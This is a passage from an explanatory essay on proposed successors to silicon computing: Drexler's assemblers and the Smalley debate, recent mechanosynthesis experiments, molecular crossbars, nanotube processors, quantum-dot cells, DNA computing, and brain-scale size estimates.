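| 2 | First-generation solution-based systems | Machines that work in a liquid and can position reactive molecules |
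| 3 | Inert environments, diamondoid materials | A sealed, dry workspace and stiff, diamond-like parts |
| 4 | Macroscopic manufacturing systems | Enough small machines working together to make large products |

Stage 2 is the most demanding because its machines must be simple enough to build from soft molecules in a liquid, but precise enough to make parts for a stiff machine with a dry interior. Merkle compared such intermediate machines to base camps on a mountain.

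According to the online essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, Drexler's popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation* forecast assemblers within 30 years, a period that ended in 2016. In 2004 Freitas and Merkle thought one to two decades plausible and reported that most estimates ranged from one to four decades, of which only the longer ones can still come true.

### The chemists' objections of 1990

Garfinkel, a science journalist who had studied chemistry at MIT, showed Drexler's papers to chemists and physicists he respected, and many of them laughed. Robert Silbey, a chemistry professor at MIT, objected that molecules vibrate and bend, so they would not behave like the rigid parts in Drexler's drawings. Drexler replied that every machine vibrates and bends, and that he had calculated how much this would matter. For rod logic, Drexler's argument was stronger, because the error rate falls very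 steeply as the parts are made stiffer.

Rick Danheiser, another MIT chemist, objected more specifically that some knobs in Drexler's early rod logic contained four-atom rings of a notoriously unstable kind. The best-known example, cyclobutadiene, begins to react with itself at about 25 kelvin. Drexler answered that the ring reacts when it meets other molecules and does not fall apart by itself, and that in a machine it would never meet another ring. He telephoned Danheiser, who, by Drexler's account, agreed. Garfinkel was not satisfied, and asked how the machine would keep stray molecules out and whether jolts from its own operation might set the rings off.

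Garfinkel also complained that the argument could never end. If a chemist showed that one arrangement of atoms was unstable, Drexler could propose another, and nobody can prove that no arrangement would work. This is a fair criticism of how hard the proposal was to test, but it also means that the chemists' objections applied to particular designs and could not rule out assemblers in general.

### Smalley's fingers

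The best-known critic was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, the hollow carbon molecules. He was also a leading advocate of US government spending on nanotechnology. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space around the reaction. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would not come off. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes his conclusion that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

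Drexler replied in an open letter, and the two continued the argument in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler said he had never proposed such fingers. The atoms in a reactive molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine needs to hold only the molecule. Enzymes also work without fingers, as do ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins.

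Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and so cannot make silicon, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. An enzyme-like tool that worked without water, he argued, would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would take the place of the liquid, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would certainly cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that the reactions that would work reliably must form "a very, very short list".

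Drexler won the argument about fingers because his designs do not use them. Smalley's last objection was much better. He asked how many reactions a machine can drive reliably just by pushing and pulling. Only experiments could settle that, and in 2003 neither man had the data. The New Atlantis wrote the following year that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That was a reasonable verdict on the claim that it was impossible, but it did not show that his designs would work.

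The US National Research Council took a similar view in a 2006 review that Congress had requested. Its committee accepted that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but found that nobody could reliably predict which reactions the systems would carry out, or how fast, accurate and efficient they would become. It recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theoretical models.

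### The case for soft machines

Richard Jones, a British physicist, agrees with Drexler that living cells prove that sophisticated nanotechnology is possible, but argues in *The slow road to digital matter* that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from them. Inside a cell, random collisions constantly knock molecules about, surfaces attract each other strongly, and water is so viscous at that scale that inertia hardly matters. Cells exploit these conditions by using random motion to bring their parts together and building machines that work by changing shape. Gears, rods and bearings come from engineering at larger scales, where these effects matter little.

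Jones's argument is strongest against the early stages of Drexler's route, which take place in water. It is weaker against a finished computer with its moving parts sealed in a dry housing, although heat and sticky surfaces would still be a problem. Soft machines also have limits. Seet and colleagues point out that DNA logic gates tend to be very slow, because they depend on molecules drifting together and bonds breaking.

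Practice has mostly matched Jones's view. The statistician Cosma Shalizi found *Engines of Creation* convincing in about 1990. In a July 2026 addition to an online notebook entry, *Nanotechnology* (1995), Shalizi observes that even people Drexler inspired ended up on projects that were "more wet, stochastic and dirty" than rigid machines built atom by atom.

DNA is the clearest example. In 2006 Paul Rothemund showed how to fold a long DNA strand into almost any flat shape by adding short strands that pin it together. The shapes were about 100 nanometres across, with details as small as about 6 nanometres. The technique fits Drexler's stage 1a well, but the rods in his computer are only 1 nanometre wide, and DNA is much softer than diamond.

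### Placing atoms one at a time

In 1989 a team at IBM spelled out the company's logo in xenon atoms. Time's *The Engines of Creation* credits this with bringing nanotechnology into research laboratories. The atoms only rested on a metal surface, without the strong bonds that hold a solid part together. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* notes that the technique had no practical use at that point.

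The most advanced mechanosynthesis so far comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the work, traces these papers back to more than two decades of the two men's theoretical studies.

The company's method is a variation on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures a tiny current between the two. Researchers rarely know exactly how the atoms at the needle's point are arranged, so the needle is a poor tool for precise chemistry. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues reversed the arrangement in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025). They moved a flat silicon chip over a surface dotted with tall molecules of known structure. Each molecule acts as a needle that images the chip and can also add atoms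 to it or remove them.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used this method to build with carbon. Their tool molecule is a small diamond-like cage on three legs. A germanium atom at the top holds a pair of carbon atoms, and an iodine atom caps the pair. The work takes place in a vacuum at 4 kelvin:

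1. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip's hydrogen-coated surface, leaving two reactive spots.
2. A higher voltage knocks the iodine off the tool, away from the building site, and exposes the reactive carbon.
3. With the voltage off, the microscope brings the chip and the tool together, going 50 picometres deeper on each attempt and taking a new image after each one.
4. The carbon bonds to the chip. As the two sides separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair stays behind and settles across both spots.

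The team then added more carbon pairs, using a fresh tool molecule each time.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps would succeed in a row about 70% of the time. The largest pattern was an X made of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The team identified its products by comparing microscope images with simulations.

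These results refute Smalley's claim that precise chemistry of this kind needs an enzyme and a liquid, but they also show why he was worried. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the same tool was used on bare silicon, without two prepared reactive spots, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Because the results were so unpredictable, the team could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row.

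Drexler had told Smalley that a chemist who gets the wrong product should change the conditions, and this is what the company did. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten atoms one after another. (Even a perfect run of 163 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%.)

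Smalley's list of reliable reactions is therefore no longer empty, but still short. The company can remove hydrogen and silicon, and it can add pairs of carbon atoms to silicon or to carbon already there. Diamond-like machine parts would need many more kinds of operation, including ones that build upwards in three dimensions. A single rod-logic gate takes up 16 cubic nanometres, enough for about 2,800 carbon atoms at the density of diamond.

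Reliability is even further from what is needed. Placing a first carbon pair succeeds about 93% of the time, which is a failure rate nearly seven million times what Drexler allowed for his simplest assembler. At that rate, 100 placements in a row would succeed about once in a thousand tries. Correcting mistakes would help a great deal, and Blue and colleagues have begun to do so by removing a loose silicon atom that one operation had left on the surface. But the microscope has to take an image after each attempt, which is far too slow for billions of atoms.

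Haikelson (2026), in a Hebrew article for Ynet, reports that MIT researchers arranged about 40,000 atoms in a planned pattern inside a crystal. That is over 2,000 times as many atoms as in the carbon X, but rearranging atoms within a crystal does not produce a separate moving part. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules, according to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026). Such automation could make placement much faster. The complete molecular factory remains a long-term goal, as Ventura (2026) acknowledges in *Engines of Creation at 40*, an otherwise optimistic survey.

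### Mechanical logic that does exist

Engineers can make mechanical logic without an assembler if they accept larger parts. In 1990 a group at the University of Minnesota made sliding logic elements about 30 microns across, according to Freitas. In 1996 researchers at IBM in Zurich used a microscope probe to push ball-shaped carbon molecules along a copper surface like beads on an abacus. The 50-nanometre latch of the same year was smaller than most such devices, but it was only one part.

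Romero, Mauranyapin and colleagues at the University of Queensland (2022) described a more capable gate in *Scalable nanomechanical logic gate*. It is a square silicon nitride membrane, 80 microns wide and 80 nanometres thick, that vibrates about 4 million times a second. When the waves driving it reach a certain strength, the membrane jumps from a small vibration, which represents 0, to a large one, which represents 1. For a NAND gate, a steady pump wave keeps the membrane at 1. Each input wave partly cancels the pump, and it takes both to bring the membrane down to 0.

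The gate made no errors in 6,000 operations. Its output has the same frequency as its inputs, so one gate could in principle drive the next. Earlier designs were weak in this respect. But the team tested the gates one at a time, using electrodes to create the waves and a laser to read the result.

The gate is also much larger than Drexler's designs. Forty thousand of his complete computers would fit on the face of one membrane, and a million membranes laid side by side would cover a square 8 centimetres wide. The fastest operation took 10 milliseconds and used about 23 femtojoules, or 8 million times the Landauer limit. Romero and colleagues calculate that much smaller versions could run at gigahertz speeds and come close to that limit. They would still use over 200 times as much energy as Drexler predicted for a rod-logic gate, because his figure is far below the limit.

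Merkle and colleagues think their computer of bars and hinges could be well suited to nanoscale manufacture because it does not need a large set of complicated parts, but they concede that manufacture at that scale is difficult. Frank reports their estimate that one of its NAND gates would be about 74,000 times as efficient as any possible irreversible computer, but adds that someone must first develop molecular manufacturing.

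### Impossible, difficult or unfunded

There is little evidence that the laws of physics forbid an assembler. Time reports that even sceptics accept this, and the Ottawa researchers have carried out several of the basic operations. But nobody has shown that a whole assembler would work, and a machine that depends on millions of steps could fail even if each kind of step is possible.

Drexler's supporters often blame a lack of money. Smalley believed that frightening speculation about nanotechnology threatened public support for research, and the Foresight Institute thinks he dismissed assemblers to protect government funding. Drexler told him that the "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had held back American progress. Jones finds this unconvincing, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a scientific career, and an American quarrel could not have stopped researchers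 in China. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* expresses doubt about its writer's earlier belief that a credible fear of hostile research would have led the military to develop the technology.

Money clearly matters to some extent. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company paid for the carbon experiments, and the resulting paper has 47 authors. More programmes like this in the 1990s might have produced the same results sooner. But a large, well-equipped team has so far reached 18 atoms, which suggests the work is also very hard. Jones listed six practical obstacles in 2005 and thinks researchers have made little progress on them since.

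The lack of a useful product along the way helps to explain why money was short. Chip makers could sell each generation of silicon and use the income to develop the next. Drexler's early stages did lead to valuable products, but these drew researchers away from his goal. People who learned to design proteins, fold DNA or package drugs in self-assembling particles had good reasons to continue with medicine and biology, and little reason to build a primitive machine whose main use was to make a better one. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* describes the same pattern in electronics and medicine, where people were excited about things like better lasers and drug delivery. The Ottawa group hopes its methods will be useful for molecular electronics and silicon-based quantum devices, which would give atomic placement a market long before anyone could build an assembler.

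Jones says many people in Silicon Valley now expect advanced AI to solve the remaining problems. This reverses the reasoning of the 1990s, when molecular computers were expected to help make superintelligence possible. He thinks AI might well speed up progress if the obstacle was political, but is less sure it would help if the mechanical approach itself is mistaken. Frank and Shukla, who favour reversible computing, thought in 2021 that the atomically precise fabrication needed for rod logic might not exist for some decades.

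## Molecular wires, nanotubes, quantum dots and DNA as successors to silicon

Rod logic was the most detailed design for a molecular computer, but many forecasters expected silicon's successor to be electronic or chemical. Laboratories could test those ideas, and by 2000 they had made switches from molecules, transistors from carbon nanotubes and logic cells from quantum dots. They had also used strands of DNA to solve a small mathematical puzzle. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), counted nanotubes and DNA among "more than enough new computing technologies" to keep computing power growing for a long time.

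### A molecule between two wires

In 1974 Ari Aviram of IBM and the chemist Mark Ratner proposed a molecule that would let current through in only one direction. Chemists can make vast numbers of identical molecules in a single flask, so molecular parts seemed likely to be cheap as well as small, but they were difficult to connect.

Hewlett-Packard and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) chose a simple wiring layout, the crossbar. Two sets of parallel wires cross at right angles with a film of molecules between them, and every crossing is a switch. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 wires has a million switches but only 2,000 wires to connect to the outside.

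*Electronically Configurable Molecular-Based Logic Gates*, published by Collier, Wong and colleagues in July 1999, reported the first test of such switches. The switches used rotaxanes, dumbbell-shaped molecules with a ring threaded onto them. Each junction started out closed and passed a few tenths of a nanoamp at 2 volts. Applying at least 0.7 volts in the other direction oxidised the molecules and reduced the current by a factor of 60 to 80. The change was permanent, so each switch could be set only once.

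Several closed junctions that share an output wire form an OR gate, because a high voltage on any input sends current to the output. The team made a three-input OR gate and then turned it into a two-input one by opening the third junction. They also made an AND gate whose high output was about 15 times its low output. With ordinary resistors, the ratio could have been two at most.

James Heath, who led the UCLA group, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Molecular Computer Takes a Major Stride* that a device the size of a grain of sand might match 100 workstations, and that he hoped to get there in about a decade. The group's gates were still far from that goal. Each junction contained several million molecules, and the wires were microns wide, much wider than the features on silicon chips of the time.

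Collier and colleagues expected the switches to shrink to molecular size without losing much performance, but the currents make this doubtful. If 3 million molecules shared 0.3 nanoamps equally, each carried about 600 electrons per second. A short wire with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads needs about 600 electrons to reach 1 volt, so a single molecule would take about a second to charge it. Part of the junction's resistance came from a layer of aluminium oxide, and a better contact would have helped, but designers would still have had to increase the current many millions of times to compete with silicon.

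It was also unclear how much the molecules contributed to the switching. Dumbbells without rings switched in much the same way, so the ring's movement did not cause it. An aluminium top electrode worked only with another metal, such as titanium, beneath it, and the team could not tell whether the titanium reacted with the molecules. In control tests, simple fatty molecules did not switch like the rotaxanes, which was good evidence that the rotaxanes mattered. In 2004, however, Hewlett-Packard researchers found that junctions with platinum and titanium electrodes switched similarly with three very different molecules, and traced the effect mainly to the electrodes. The company later developed metal-oxide switches, which it called memristors.

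In 2000, Collier, Mattersteig and colleagues made a reusable switch from catenanes, pairs of interlocked rings, on a silicon electrode. It opened at +2 volts, closed at −2 volts and could repeat the cycle many times. James Ellenbogen, a molecular electronics specialist at the Mitre Corporation, said in HPCwire's *Science & Engineering News* (2000) that it "takes your breath away". IBM and Motorola had their own projects, and the Clinton administration planned to spend almost $500 million a year on nanotechnology.

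Chemical reactions never work perfectly, so some junctions in a large molecular circuit will always be faulty. As a solution, Collier and colleagues pointed to Teramac, an experimental Hewlett-Packard supercomputer made from partly defective components. Software located the bad parts and connected the good ones into a working machine. This approach handles defects present from the start well, provided the wires leading to them work, but it helps much less with switches that fail during a calculation. In one later molecular memory, 25 of the 36 junctions worked. A 160,000-bit memory that Heath's group published in 2007 was extremely dense, but it had many faulty bits and its switches wore out quickly.

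Even a perfect crossbar of this kind has no gain: its switches cannot use a weak signal to control a stronger one. A signal that loses 10% of its strength at each gate has 12% left after twenty gates. A transistor can provide gain because it has a third terminal. In 2001 Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported transistors with a channel one molecule long, and simple circuits made from them, that seemed to provide the gain the crossbar lacked.

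Jan Hendrik Schön's reports of molecular transistors at Bell Labs were fraudulent. Other physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical noise. In September 2002 an outside committee found that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and Bell Labs dismissed him. The crossbar experiments did not depend on his data, but his results had been the best evidence that molecular devices could amplify a signal. In 2005 Hewlett-Packard described a latch that restores signals inside a crossbar using power from a clock, which answered in principle the objection that signals would fade without amplification. Researchers still measure the conductance of single molecules, but nobody has built a general-purpose processor from them.

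### Kurzweil's cubic inch of nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a tube about a nanometre across. The tube conducts like a metal or a semiconductor, depending on the angle at which the sheet is rolled. A semiconducting tube can replace the silicon channel of a transistor, with a nearby electrode turning its current on and off. Cees Dekker's group in Delft made such a transistor in 1998.

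Kurzweil claimed that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as the human brain. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, so the cubic inch would have to perform 2 × 10^22. If each calculation takes a thousand switching operations and each switch operates a billion times a second, the block would need 2 × 10^16 switches, and each could occupy a cube about 94 nanometres wide. A nanotube transistor and some wiring would easily fit in that space.

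The heat is a much harder problem. If every switching operation released only the Landauer minimum, the block would give off 58 kilowatts. At Thornton's figure for a gate in 28-nanometre silicon, it would give off about 13 gigawatts, the output of a dozen large power stations. Kurzweil's claim is geometrically reasonable, but achieving it would require either reversible logic or an enormous reduction in switching energy.

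Manufacturing was the more immediate obstacle. Big semiconductor companies began investigating nanotubes in the 1990s but ran into fabrication problems that seemed too hard to solve, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We'll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*. About a third of the tubes in an ordinary batch are metallic, and a transistor containing one never turns off properly. The tubes also have to lie in the right places and point the right way. Many researchers moved to graphene, flat sheets of carbon, after 2004.

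Max Shulaker and colleagues at Stanford made the first nanotube computer in 2013. It had 178 transistors, ran at about 1 kHz and supported one instruction, which subtracted one number from another and jumped to a different place in the program if the result was negative. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional* explains that a conditional instruction of this kind can carry out any calculation, given enough time and memory.

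The researchers then stacked more than 2 million nanotube transistors and over a million memory cells in three layers on top of a silicon circuit. This is a step towards Kurzweil's idea of building upwards, because nanotube layers can be made without the high temperatures that would damage the circuits below. But a cubic inch of circuitry with layers 94 nanometres apart would have about 270,000 layers.

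In 2019 Shulaker's group, by then at MIT, made a 16-bit processor with more than 14,000 nanotube transistors. Intel's 8086 had about 29,000 transistors in 1978. Science News' *A chip made with carbon nanotubes, not silicon, marks a computing milestone* suggested that silicon's dominance might be ending. IEEE Spectrum's *A Carbon Nanotube Microprocessor Mature Enough to Say Hello* (2019) took its title from the program the chip ran for its debut.

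The group had made some metallic tubes tolerable by avoiding the combinations of gates that they disturb most. This lowered the required purity from 99.999999% to 99.99%, which suppliers could provide. If each transistor contained ten tubes, the processor would have had about 14 metallic ones. At the same rate, a chip with a billion transistors would have a million, so scaling up still requires purer material or more tolerant circuits.

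A year later, researchers made nanotube transistors in commercial facilities with the equipment used for silicon, as reported in Future Timeline's *Carbon nanotube transistors make the leap from lab to factory floor* (2020). This removed one objection to the technology but did not give chip makers a reason to switch while silicon was still improving. At the end of 2026, nearly all processors were still silicon.

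### Quantum-dot cells

A quantum dot is a region so small that adding a single electron noticeably changes its energy. In 1993 Craig Lent and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame proposed quantum-dot cellular automata, a way to compute with dots that needs no current flowing between gates.

Each cell has four dots at the corners of a square and two electrons that can hop between them. The electrons repel each other, so they settle at opposite corners. One diagonal represents 0 and the other represents 1. The electrons also repel those in a neighboring cell, pushing them onto the same diagonal, so a row of cells passes a bit along like a wire.

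Three rows of cells form a logic gate by meeting at a central cell, which takes the majority value of their bits. Fixing one input at 0 makes this an AND gate for the other two, and fixing it at 1 makes it an OR gate. Cells that touch only at their corners tend to take opposite values, which provides a NOT gate.

Eugene Leitl, a regular contributor to the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed how technology might transform human life, thought highly of quantum-dot cells. In *Forbes Magazine discusses AI and the Singularity*, Leitl (1998) called them "the end of the line for integration density in conventional molecular circuitry", especially if stacked in three dimensions. Leitl also thought optical chip manufacturing would probably reach its limit at features of about 100 nanometres. Chip makers went well past that limit, but quantum-dot cells stayed in the laboratory.

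The main trouble is temperature. The energy that keeps two neighbouring cells in agreement comes from the repulsion between electrons. For square cells separated by a gap as wide as the cell, adding up the repulsions gives

E ≈ 0.2 × e² / (4πεa),

where e is the charge of an electron, a is the distance between dots along the side of the cell, and ε measures how much the surrounding material weakens the repulsion. With dots 20 nanometres apart in a typical semiconductor, which weakens the repulsion about tenfold, E is 0.24 zJ. At room temperature, kT is 17 times that, so heat would scramble the cells immediately.

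In a molecular cell with dots 1 nanometre apart in a vacuum, E is about 47 zJ, or 11 kT at room temperature, so heat would put only about one pair of neighbours in 90,000 out of agreement at any moment. That error rate is still too high for a computer with millions of cells. The 20-nanometre cell would have to be cooled to about 1.5 kelvin to do equally well.

The Notre Dame group built cells from small aluminium islands and had a working logic gate by 1999, but the gate ran at less than a tenth of a degree above absolute zero. Smaller cells can work at higher temperatures but are harder to make. Each cell needs exactly two mobile electrons and nearly identical dots, and a stray charge trapped nearby can push it permanently into one state.

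A plain row of identical cells also has nothing to make a bit move forwards. Later designs added a clock that releases and then fixes groups of cells in turn, which moves bits in one direction and restores weak signals. The clock needs wiring, although the original appeal of the cells was that they needed almost none.

One version uses tiny magnets in place of electrons. Bernstein, Cavin and colleagues reviewed it alongside the electronic cells in *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches*. Magnets can hold their states at room temperature, but they switch more slowly than transistors. In 2018 a group at the University of Alberta made an OR gate a few nanometres across by removing single hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface, the same operation the Ottawa researchers use to prepare their building sites. The gate worked at about 4 kelvin, and the group needed a microscope to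 set its inputs and read the result.

### Adleman's seven-node puzzle

DNA is a different kind of molecular computer because nobody has to wire the molecules together. Each strand is a string of four chemical bases, A, C, G and T. A sticks to T and C to G, so matching strands join by themselves in a liquid.

*Molecular Computation of Solutions to Combinatorial Problems* (1994) describes how Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, used DNA to look for a route through a network. The network had seven nodes, numbered 0 to 6, joined by one-way links. The route had to start at 0, finish at 6 and visit every other node exactly once. The only solution was 0→1→2→3→4→5→6.

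Adleman gave each node a random sequence of 20 bases. Node 3, for example, was GCTATTCGAG CTTAAAGCTA. Each link was a strand made from the second half of the node it left and the first half of the node it entered. The link 2→3 therefore ended in GCTATTCGAG, and the link 3→4 began with CTTAAAGCTA. A third strand, matching the whole of node 3, could stick to both and hold them end to end while an enzyme joined them. (Links from node 0 and to node 6 contained the whole sequence of that node.)

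1. Adleman mixed about 3 × 10^13 copies of each link with the connecting strands. Within hours, they had joined into strands representing random routes.
2. A copying reaction, the polymerase chain reaction, multiplied only the routes that began at 0 and ended at 6.
3. Adleman sorted the strands by length in a gel and kept those with 140 bases, enough for seven nodes. This was meant to remove shorter routes such as 0→1→3→4→5→6.
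4. Magnetic beads carrying the matching sequence for node 1 pulled out the strands that contained it. Adleman repeated this for nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5. The route 0→3→2→3→4→5→6 has the right length and the right ends, but it misses node 1 and so was lost here.
5. A final round of copying showed that some DNA was left, so a route existed. Further copying reactions measured how far along the strand each node lay and confirmed the order.

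Adleman's experiment took seven days. Srivastava (2005) points out in *Fear Not Traveling Salesmen, DNA Computing is Here to Save the Day* that an average person could solve the same puzzle in a few minutes. The experiment was interesting for its number of operations and its energy efficiency. If half the links joined up, the first step performed about 10^14 operations, and Adleman thought 10^20 entirely plausible with more DNA. Each joining used about 50 zJ, only 17 times the Landauer limit. Supercomputers of the time performed at most 10^9 operations per joule, about 20 billion times fewer than the DNA did.

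Spread over seven days, 10^14 operations come to about 170 million per second, far below the 10^12 of the fastest supercomputer that Adleman cited. With 10^20 operations, the rate would be about 1.7 × 10^14 per second, just inside the brain range. But each operation only joins two strands. One group of molecules can't be programmed to add while another compares, and Adleman acknowledged that multiplying two 100-digit numbers would be a "daunting task" for DNA. Many of the joinings also duplicate one another. MC Press Online's *What's Next?* reports a complaint that most of the 100 trillion answers in the test tube were repeats or wrong.

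Adleman also recognised that the amount of DNA would grow exponentially with the size of the network. Suppose that every node has a link to every other, and that the test tube must hold one strand for each possible order of visiting them:

| Nodes | Possible routes | DNA needed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 120 | far too little to see |
| 20 | 6.4 × 10^15 | 1.4 milligrams |
| 25 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 7 kilograms |
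| 30 | 3 × 10^29 | 100,000 tonnes |

Sparser networks need less DNA, but the amount soon grows beyond what any laboratory can handle. Massive parallelism reduces the time spent on each candidate route, but an electronic computer can use a better algorithm to avoid checking most of them. A standard method keeps track of which sets of nodes can be visited and where each route ends, which takes about 10^12 steps for 30 nodes.

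Adleman thought DNA might compete on certain search problems and called for better molecular algorithms. Others, including Erik Winfree at the California Institute of Technology, tried to make DNA computing more flexible. Winfree designed DNA tiles that calculate by fitting together in particular patterns, and by one estimate, a tube of them could perform 10 trillion additions per second. Researchers have since built DNA circuits that recognise simple patterns and respond to other molecules. These circuits are useful where the data are already chemical, but they are much too slow to replace a processor.

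### Keyes's and Landauer's tests

Landauer and his IBM colleague Robert Keyes had followed proposed successors to the transistor for decades, and they thought many inventors had not asked what a computer requires of its parts. In *The Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Keyes (1992) starts from the fact that a signal may pass through hundreds or thousands of devices, losing strength and picking up noise each time. A transistor corrects this by connecting its output to a standard voltage, either the supply or ground. The incoming signal only determines which, so a slightly wrong 1 comes out as a correct 1.

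A transistor's tolerance for variation depends on its gain. In a good transistor, a small charge controls 100 or 1,000 times as much charge, so the output changes over only a narrow range of inputs. Outside that range, neither the exact input nor small flaws in the device affect the output. Keyes valued this tolerance because a manufacturer has to make millions of switches very cheaply and cannot adjust them one by one.

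His main example of failure was the tunnel diode, which many engineers once expected to produce very fast computers. It has two stable states, and a small extra current can switch it from one to the other, but only if the designer sets it very close to the point at which it switches. An experimenter can do that for one diode, but it is much harder to do for 100,000 mass-produced ones at varying temperatures.

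Landauer, in *Can We Switch by Control of Quantum Mechanical Transmission?* (1989), compared a good switch to a door or a tap, which works whenever somebody pushes hard enough. But many quantum devices conducted only at particular input values and would fail if pushed too far. Landauer added that smaller devices must be more reliable than the ones they replace, because a computer will contain more of them. Very small devices also have higher electrical resistance than the wires that connect them, which makes it hard to pass signals on.

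He even objected to the idea of computing without any loss of energy. Real machines have imperfections, so they must keep restoring their signals, which means discarding errors as heat. This is a serious problem for machines that let waves or particles run freely, but less so for adiabatic chips, whose supply rails set the voltage again at every gate. These chips still lose some energy, as Landauer said they must.

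Collier and colleagues argued that the wide gap between high and low currents would protect their gates from noise. They also used a higher voltage to set a switch than to read it, so that normal operation would not change it by accident. Small variations in size mattered little, because the voltage across the junction set the switch. These points answer Landauer's complaint about critical adjustment fairly well but do not address gain. Mark Reed of Yale, whose group had also made a reusable molecular switch, called molecular devices "astonishingly easy" to make but doubted whether anyone would find a way to fix billions of them in place and connect them.

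The candidates failed in different places:

| Device | Gain | Speed | Reliability | Wiring | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular crossbar | None without added circuits | Very small currents | Faulty and short-lived junctions | Simple grid | Cheap film, difficult contacts |
| Nanotube transistor | Yes | Fast in principle, slow in early processors | Metallic tubes | Same as silicon | Possible in existing factories |
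| Quantum-dot cell | From an added clock | Fast in principle | Needs extreme cold or molecular size | Short links only, plus clock lines | Nearly identical cells |
| DNA | Copying reactions | Hours or days | Errors in joining and sorting | None needed | Cheap strands, much laboratory work |

Nanotubes come closest to succeeding silicon because a nanotube transistor keeps the gain, standard voltages and wiring of a silicon one and changes only the material of the channel. For the same reason, it offers a smaller improvement than the forecasters wanted. In *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues calculated how far any switch that moves electrons over an energy barrier could shrink. At their limit of about 1.5 nanometres, a square centimetre packed with switches running at full speed would release megawatts of heat, whatever the material.

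Landauer (1997), in *Fashions in Science and Technology*, also blamed the way research is funded. After the semiconductor laser was invented in 1962, engineers considered computing with light but soon found that such devices could not do everything a computer needs. Enthusiasts revived the idea in the 1980s, attracted much press coverage and ran into the same problems. Advocates need money, so they write papers and organise conferences, while sceptics gain little by speaking up. Nobody has much reason to record why a field was abandoned, so the next group may repeat the mistake.

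Landauer's scepticism could be misplaced. In 1989 he listed neural networks among the widely advocated new approaches to computer logic whose supporters were sometimes carried away. Neural networks later became very successful, though as programs running on transistors. Keyes warned that the supposed limits of silicon were "fragile", since they came from simple models and engineers had repeatedly found ways around them.

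The chip industry took the alternatives seriously enough to give them a chapter, *Emerging Research Devices* (2005), in its official forecast, the ITRS. In *Device Proposals beyond Silicon CMOS*, Solomon called them a "weird device menagerie" and noted that most were not new.

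## How much thinking would fit in a sugar cube

None of these devices displaced the silicon chip, but forecasters could still estimate what a solid block of them would do. They took the speed, size and power consumption of one small part, calculated how many parts would match an estimate of the brain's computing power, and worked out how much space and electricity those parts would need.

### Drexler's coffee mug

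In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler based such an estimate on the brain's structure instead of on operations per second. He thought that programming a genuinely intelligent machine would need new science, which put it "beyond firm projection". Copying a brain seemed safer to forecast. Molecular machines would map the brain cell by cell, and engineers would then build an artificial part for each natural one and connect the parts in the same pattern. The engineers could do this without understanding how thought works, as long as they knew how neurons work.

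Drexler first compared the speeds of brains and electronics. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, respond in thousandths of a second, and the fastest experimental switches of the time were about 100 million times faster. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. The smaller ratio limits the overall speed, so an electronic copy of a brain would think about a million times as fast as the original.

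To estimate the size, he assumed one electronic switch and one tiny mechanical computer for each of the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses. The computer would adjust the switch as the device learned.

| Part | Total volume |
|---|---|
| 10^15 computers, 0.0003 cubic microns each | 0.3 cm³ |
| Memory: 3.7 kilobytes of fast storage and 275 kilobytes of tape per computer | 0.3 cm³ |
| Wires and switches | just over 0.01 cm³ |

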